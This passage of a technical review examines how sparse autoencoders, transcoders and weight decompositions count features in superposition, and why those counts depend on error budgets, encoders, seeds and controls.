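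Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled when a dictionary would go on doing this instead of learning new features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and gets nᵢ of the N latents, training minimises

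p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it has nᵢ latents. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough, so a dictionary of N latents would learn the N most common features. For a manifold, suppose the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β), and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Extra latents keep reducing the loss for a long time if β is small, and features quickly become rare down the list if α is large.

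At the optimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is greater than α, this falls slowly enough for the latents to spread down the list, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common manifolds take nearly all the latents, and

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only 40 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and all the others were either present or absent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used its remaining latents for the manifold.

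The number of latents in use keeps growing in both regimes, because the model has an unlimited supply of rare features. We therefore can't use growth in this count as the dictionary widens to determine which regime a real dictionary is in. The count would level off only if the layer had finitely many features and, for each manifold, extra latents eventually stopped reducing the loss.

In experiments on artificial manifolds, whether the second condition held depended on the shape. A circle of fixed radius could take dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling, and some other shapes took thousands. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off early and the dictionaries did not tile the manifold. Michaud and colleagues say this is arguably their most important observation, because real features may vary in strength in the same way.

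The encoder probably explains this result. A ReLU latent is active when the input's component along some direction exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low enough for the latent to be active at a radius of 0.5, then at a radius of 2 the latent is active for every input within at least 75 degrees of that direction, so it can't represent only a narrow arc. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest activations. Because this compares latents with one another, it could still select the nearest one at any radius. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK dictionaries.

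Michaud and colleagues looked at how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's in real dictionaries. This similarity should be close to 1 if many latents crowd onto one low-dimensional manifold. Its distribution differed somewhat between language and vision models. Michaud and colleagues left open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way, since nobody knows α or β for a trained network.

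In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) directly measured how many latents one concept takes up in layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as age, temperature, weekday and colour. Moving an activation along a concept's manifold, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the manifolds affect what the model does.

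A manifold that fits in a three-dimensional subspace needs only three directions if the dictionary uses the same three for every point. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE with 8 or 16 latents per dimension. For each manifold, they selected latents one by one, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of selected latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

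Counting latents therefore overstates the number of such concepts. With the multidimensional blocks that Fel and colleagues used on DINOv3, each concept could count as one. But Bhalla and colleagues averaged over dictionaries of only two widths, so their result doesn't show whether the number of latents per concept keeps rising as the dictionary widens.

They also tried to recover the groups from the latents' activity, using a statistical model to find pairs that are active together more or less often than their other connections would predict. Because the model also links latents that are rarely active together, it could in principle group base64 latents for letters and digits, which a search for co-occurring latents would miss. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Counting groups instead of latents might give a steadier total, but Bhalla and colleagues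 consider the grouping unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

### Latents that recur across training runs

Another way to exclude arbitrary divisions is to count only the latents that reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. The training runs differed only in their seeds. A latent counted as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

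About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones on average, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, so recurrence seems to depend on something the network has learned.

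Restricting the count to stable latents doesn't remove its dependence on the method, however. The shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for different dictionaries of the same width convert into these counts:

| SAE type | Active latents k | Variance explained | Share stable | Stable latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 17.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 13.2 |
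| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 10.6 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 12.8 |

The ReLU dictionary has the most stable latents and the largest error. The last two rows have the same error, but their counts differ by a fifth. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter cosine threshold would lower all the counts. With longer training, the share of latents that did not recur fell at first, then settled at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

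Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that was much the same in every run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided up the plane differently.

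Bhalla and colleagues had predicted such disagreement for curved concepts, which a dictionary can tile in many equally good ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that dictionaries trained with different seeds will agree more reliably on the subspace than on the directions within it. If so, the dimension of the subspace may be well defined even where the number of features in it is not.

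### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

So far, the best evidence for a plateau has been the levelling-off of effective features in small parity networks. A much larger example comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who divided up a model's weights. Their model is a transformer with four layers, 768 residual dimensions and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces,

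W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece is a rank-one component, which measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. The number of components, C, can exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix. The components and a small remainder add up exactly to the matrix.

A second network estimates how much each component matters at each position in a text, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training makes these numbers as small as possible, so that the model needs few components at a time. It also requires that unneeded components can be removed: if g = 0, multiplying the component by any number from 0 to 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. If g = 1, the component must stay at full strength.

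This has to hold for every combination of removals, including partial ones. There are too many to test, so training uses random combinations and others found by an optimiser that maximises the damage. This method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

Suppose the model processes all base64 text with one component, uvᵀ. An SAE could replace a base64 latent with one for letters and one for digits, because each is zero when the other is active. If the weight component were split the same way, each half would need full strength on its own kind of text. But the rule allows the digit component to stay on while the model processes letters, and the output would then be twice as large as it should be. Halving the strength of each component would avoid this, but the model would then need both on all base64 text, so the split would have no benefit.

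Bushnaq and colleagues tested the argument by training decompositions with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original 38,912 components. In each case, about 6,500 to 7,000 components were live, meaning active at least once per million tokens. The error and the number of components in use at a time also stayed about the same.

For comparison, they trained transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, with roughly 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Nearly all of these latents were live at both sizes. In one type of transcoder, 57% of the latents in the small dictionary had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of components between the smallest and largest decompositions. The 2.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because components from different decompositions rarely resembled each other.

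### What the plateau depends on

The plateau shows that the number of live components doesn't depend on how many the researchers provide, though it does depend on how they define "live". For the original decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues also report 9,972 live components when they count those with an average importance above one in a million, over 40% more than the count based on activity. They prefer average importance because components often have tiny, meaningless activations, which make an activity cut-off hard to choose. Either threshold would also exclude very rare components, just as Templeton and colleagues' threshold excluded very rare latents.

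The count also depends on the training penalties. One of them discourages components that the model needs very often, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that setting this penalty too low tends to produce fewer components, each mixing several functions. They kept the error roughly constant across the four sizes, but it wasn't zero. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the components that mattered at each position were switched on. The count of 6,500 to 7,000 therefore applies to one loss budget, though it no longer depends on the dictionary's width.

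The removal requirement holds only in part. An optimiser searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal would damage the predictions. With 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. With 80 steps it was 3.8, and with 320 steps it was 40, so the predictions bore no relation to the original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue that complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused components add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An optimiser could keep all the components that add positive noise and remove all those that add negative noise, making an otherwise correct decomposition fail. They have no definite answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the removals that researchers would realistically make, so this method also involves choosing a tolerance.

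The method's predecessor, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, was introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It aimed to minimise the number of bits needed to describe the components that a model uses on each input. In the simplest case, each active component takes log₂ C bits to identify and α bits to describe its strength. The choice of resolution is explicit, as the paper calls α "a hyperparameter controlling the resolution of our decomposition". At α = 0, all the components merge into one.

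Bushnaq and colleagues have to choose a similar setting, α, when they group their rank-one pieces into larger components, which can span several matrices. Their description length includes α bits for each piece in an active component. By their formula, with about 10,000 components, two equally common pieces should merge at α = 1 if each is needed at least 13% of the times the other is. At α = 10, the threshold is 60%. The number of components therefore depends on α, which they did not tune carefully.

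A stable count doesn't guarantee that training with different seeds will produce the same components. Across seeds, the average best cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that components write to and 0.52 for those they read from. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's predictions, as the components were, reached at most 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If these all have about the same number of components, the count could be meaningful even though the components are not unique.

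### From weight components to features

A weight component is an operation that the model performs on its activations, and it need not correspond to any one feature. For example, one pair of components in the second layer of the four-layer model directs attention to recent tokens, whatever the text is about. This pair is necessary at nearly every position and corresponds to no particular feature. Conversely, information that a bracket is open passes through many components in several layers before the model predicts the closing bracket.

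The difference is clearest for curved features. If a network arranges years on a circle, a weight matrix that reads the circle receives only two dimensions of input, so two rank-one components can perform any linear operation on it, however many years the circle holds. This helps explain why the component count doesn't grow through tiling, but it also means we can't infer from the count how many years the activations distinguish.

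The total can't measure features per dimension, because it combines matrices with very different numbers of components and a component can act on many features at once. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so together they could use up to 18,432 independent directions. Even the larger count of 9,972 live components is only 0.54 per direction. Treating each component as one feature would therefore suggest that the model doesn't need superposition. Shi and colleagues measure superposition in activations and treat weight decomposition as a separate family of methods.

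A researcher could make a closer link by counting the distinct directions that live components in later layers read from one layer's activations. This count would cover directions the network uses, and the plateau that Bushnaq and colleagues report gives some reason to expect that the count wouldn't grow with the number of components provided. It would still leave out any feature that the network represents but never reads separately, and the researcher would have to decide how similar two directions can be before they count as one.

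## Which claims about superposition a resolution-dependent count can support

The weight decomposition's count stopped growing as more components were provided, but even that count was measured at one loss budget. How much this matters depends on which claim a researcher wants to make: that a layer uses superposition at all, that it holds a certain number of features per dimension, that it has more superposition than another layer, or that training changed the amount.

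### Whether a layer uses superposition at all

A dictionary can need more than m latents to meet a budget even if the layer represents no more than m features. Suppose a layer has ten dimensions and ten perpendicular features, each either present or absent, and every input contains exactly two of them. With k = 2, ten latents reconstruct every input exactly. With k = 1, exact reconstruction needs 45 latents, one for each possible pair. That is 4.5 latents per dimension, even though the features are all perpendicular.

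Data without any features can also require more latents than dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions. By a rough calculation, a dictionary with two latents per dimension, one in each direction along every axis, would leave about 75% of the variance of such data unexplained. In the experiment, the error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents. At that rate, reducing the unexplained variance from 75% to 70% would take about six times as many latents, or 12 per dimension.

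For activations from GPT-2 small, the exponent was about −0.26, so doubling the width cut the part of the error above any floor by about 16%, compared with less than 3% for the random vectors. The activations therefore have some structure that a dictionary can exploit.

That structure might be simpler than a set of sparse features. The random vectors varied equally in every direction, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In Jeong and Kim's formula for unstructured data, the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. If trained autoencoders follow the same pattern, Gaussian data confined to about 120 dimensions would also have an exponent of −0.26. A stronger control would use Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations but no sparse features.

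Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the data. They trained SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and k = 32 on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many comparisons, the dictionaries for the random copies reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained models, and an automated score rated their latents about as interpretable. Both measures were usually much worse when the model kept its trained weights but received a fresh random vector for every token.

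A random network could meet a reconstruction budget with about as many latents as a trained one. Researchers can't make this comparison with a loss budget, because a random network predicts text very badly whether it uses its original activations or the reconstructed ones.

These results don't show that trained networks lack superposition, because random networks may have it too. If a vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same weights. A random network could therefore inherit superposition from its input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make data look sparser than it was. They passed plain Gaussian vectors through a small random network, and SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as they reconstructed outputs computed from data with real sparse features. Heap and colleagues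 leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore tests what training added. In the Pythia models, latents from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while latents from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The difference can be much larger when researchers know which features to look for. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on a transformer that had learned from chess games. Reconstructing the board from the latents gave a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights.

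A researcher who claims that a layer has more than m features should compare it with a control that has at most m. The control could be artificial activations built from m perpendicular features, with the same covariance as the real activations and a similar number of features present per input. The researcher would then train the same dictionaries on both. If the real layer needed many more latents than the control over a wide range of budgets and values of k, m perpendicular sparse features would be a poor explanation of its count. Curved features could still account for the extra latents, so a list of more than m features that one decoder can read would be more direct evidence.

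### How many features per dimension a layer holds

The earlier count for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B supports the claim that a dictionary with 38 latents per dimension is enough to meet one budget. This is useful to someone deciding how wide a dictionary to train. The count doesn't support the claim that the layer holds 38 features per dimension, because another encoder or budget gives a very different number.

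A claim about features needs support from a measurement that doesn't use the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* provides such support for its count of effective features in small networks that reverse or sort sequences. These networks stopped working at about the predicted number of dimensions.

### Which of two layers has more

SAEs with identical configurations, which Bereska and colleagues recommend, can still have different errors, so identical configurations don't guarantee the same loss budget. Two dictionaries of the same width with no dead latents also have equal live counts, whatever the layers contain.

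Comparing the layers at the same error is better, but the result can depend on which error the researcher picks. Consider two invented layers, A and B, with the same number of dimensions and the same k. Their unexplained variance falls with dictionary width as follows:

A: 0.05 + 8n^(−0.4)

B: 0.15 + 4n^(−0.4)

| Budget | Latents needed for A | Latents needed for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5,800 | 3,700 |
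| 0.25 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 0.20 | 21,000 | 57,000 |
| 0.15 | 57,000 | no width suffices |

At a budget of 0.30, A seems to have about 60% more features than B, but at 0.20, B seems to have almost three times as many as A. The curves cross at 0.25, and neither order is more correct than the other. We can say that one layer needs more latents than another only over a range of budgets in which their curves don't cross.

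Dividing the counts by the number of dimensions changes the budget at which they cross. If A had twice as many dimensions as B, the two would have equal counts per dimension at a budget of about 0.34. At 0.30, A would need more latents than B but fewer per dimension.

Some real comparisons are more stable across budgets. For the GPT-4 family models that Gao and colleagues compared, the curves move apart as dictionaries widen, so the larger model needs more latents at every budget in the measured range. Most layers of Gemma 2 can't be checked this way because they have public dictionaries at only two widths.

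The order of the layers can also depend on the type of error. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error rose from layer to layer until the last two layers, where it fell while the damage to the model's predictions kept increasing. The final layer would probably rank below some earlier ones under a reconstruction budget but above them under a loss budget.

### Whether training changed the amount

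Comparing one network before and after a change in training is easier in one respect, because the number of dimensions stays the same, but researchers disagree about the effect of adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail, and adversarial training adds such inputs to the training data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to these attacks rose with the number of features per dimension. An attacker can add a little of many overlapping features at once, so that their interference accumulates. Elhage and colleagues predicted that making a model robust would require it to give up superposition and represent fewer features.

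*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the prediction on toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In these models, features per dimension can be calculated directly from the matrix W, and adversarial training lowered it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found the same at four levels of sparsity and attributed the drop to features that are easy to attack. In one dataset, 30 features were strong and the other 70 were a thirtieth as strong. The adversarially trained models always dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary models kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

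The second result is less surprising than it looks, because each attack could change the input by a tenth of the average input length. By a rough calculation, that is at least five times the strength of a weak feature, so an attack can easily erase or imitate one. The count also has its own resolution, since Elimadi treats a feature as represented if its column in W is longer than 0.01, a length that barely affects Gorton and Lewis's measure.

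Gorton and Lewis had no matrix W for a real network, so they used SAE reconstruction error as a proxy. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. At each value of k they tested, more robust versions had lower errors. They inferred that these versions had less superposition, and couldn't think of another change that would lower the error.

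If adversarial training concentrates the activations' variance in fewer directions, a dictionary will reconstruct them better even if the number of features stays the same. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training the SAEs, but this doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. Training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as each network's activations would show how much of the improvement in reconstruction comes from this effect.

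*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training can raise or lower a network's number of effective features, a count that weights latents by their share of total activation. Bereska and colleagues tested several kinds of image classifier. The count rose to as much as double its original value when the networks had to distinguish only two classes, and fell by up to 60% when they had to distinguish ten. It tended to fall in narrow networks and rise in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

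The authors attribute this to the task's difficulty relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop features. But they could not explain why, in some cases, weak attacks during training raised the count and stronger ones lowered it.

Some of the disagreement could come from the measures. Unlike reconstruction error, the number of effective features depends on how evenly activation is spread over the latents. Suppose a network has five latents, one with 80% of the total activation and four with 5% each, which gives 2.2 effective features. If adversarial training evened out the shares, the number would rise to 5 without any new latent, and reconstruction error could fall at the same time. The effective feature count would then indicate more superposition and the reconstruction error less, even though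 the network's features were the same.

Another difference is that Gorton and Lewis held k fixed in their SAEs, while Bereska and colleagues held the sparsity penalty fixed, which lets both k and the error change when the network changes.

The choice of test images also affects the count. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18, an average of 126 latents were active in the last stage on clean images and 351 on images altered by a strong attack. Bereska and colleagues measured each network on clean images and on attacks as strong as those it was trained against, then pooled the results to estimate the trend. The trend therefore partly reflects a change in the images. Estimating it from the clean images alone would avoid this.

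The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Gorton and Lewis's toy models have five available features for each dimension. Both tasks are demanding for the network's size, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction in such cases. The published results can't separate this explanation from the differences in measurement. Applying both measures to both sets of networks would help separate them, especially with enough dictionary widths to compare whole error curves.

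Researchers can also set the ratio of features to dimensions instead of estimating it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) inserts a narrow layer just before the output of an image classifier. For a dataset with 100 classes, this layer has between 20 and 100 dimensions, so the number of classes per dimension ranges from 5 down to 1. In a synthetic version that Shi and colleagues describe, all 1,000 attacks failed once the layer had as many dimensions as classes. These experiments link feature overlap to vulnerability without a dictionary, but they count only the classes as features, and widening the layer also increases the network's capacity.

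### Whether the growth rate is more stable than the count

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares the counting problem to measuring a coastline, and cites Benoit Mandelbrot's 1967 paper on the subject. A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, so it gives a greater length. No single length is correct, but the measured length can grow at a fairly constant rate as the ruler shortens, over a wide range of rulers. On the west coast of Britain, each halving of the ruler adds about 19% to the length.

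For a layer, the budget ε would be the ruler and n(ε), the number of latents needed to meet it, would be the length. If the error fell as a pure power law, n^(−α), halving the budget would always multiply the count by 2^(1/α). We could then describe the layer by α without choosing a budget. But the fitted curves have a floor, c, and this makes the growth rate depend on the budget. For a small cut in the budget,

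percentage rise in the count per 1% cut = ε / (α(ε − c)).

In the original fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where α = 0.317 and c = 0.186, cutting the loss budget by 1% adds about 8% to the count at a budget of 0.30, 12% at 0.25 and 20% at 0.22. The rate grows without limit as the budget approaches the floor, c. This layer has no constant growth rate even within the measured range, unlike the coastline.

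The exponent α might still be useful if we report it with the floor. When Engels and colleagues switched to a stronger encoder, α fell by only 14%, from 0.317 to 0.272, while the count at a budget of 0.20 fell to about a thirtieth. But α depends on k, as Gao and colleagues found in their fits for GPT-4, and it is hard to estimate separately from the floor. A curve with a floor of 0.170 and an α of 0.25 stays within about 0.003 of the original Gemma fit at every measured width. The dictionaries' slightly different values of k could hide a difference that small.

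Even a precise α would not measure the amount of superposition. The invented layers A and B have the same α but different counts at almost every budget. The random Gaussian vectors have no features, yet their count grows fastest. Their α is 0.04, so halving the error would take over 30 million times as many latents. This makes α better suited to comparing activations with a control than to ranking layers.

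### What a report of a count should state

A report of a feature count should identify the layer, its number of dimensions and the data, including text length. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, so excerpts longer than the 64 tokens they used would probably have given a higher count at the same budget.

Readers need to know each dictionary's type, encoder, k, amount of training and threshold for calling a latent live. They also need to know whether the budget limits reconstruction error or downstream loss, and the baseline for any loss expressed as a percentage recovered. For effective features, they need an error level too.

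Authors should report the feature count at several budgets rather than one, along with the widths they measured and the fitted floor with its uncertainty, and should mark any extrapolated counts. Repeating the calculation with another encoder and other random seeds would show how much of the count comes from the method. Authors who compare two layers or networks should use the same inputs and give the range of budgets over which the order of the counts stays the same. If they claim that a layer uses superposition, they should report the same measurement for a control with at most m features. If they attribute the superposition to training, they should also report the measurement for a network with random weights.

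For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, such a report could state that, with k near 60 and an ordinary encoder, 38 latents per dimension are enough to reduce unexplained variance to 25%, and 280 are enough to reduce it to 22%. It would also state that the stronger encoder lowers these counts to 19 and 57, that the widest dictionary had about a million latents, and that the measurements included no control with random data or a random network.
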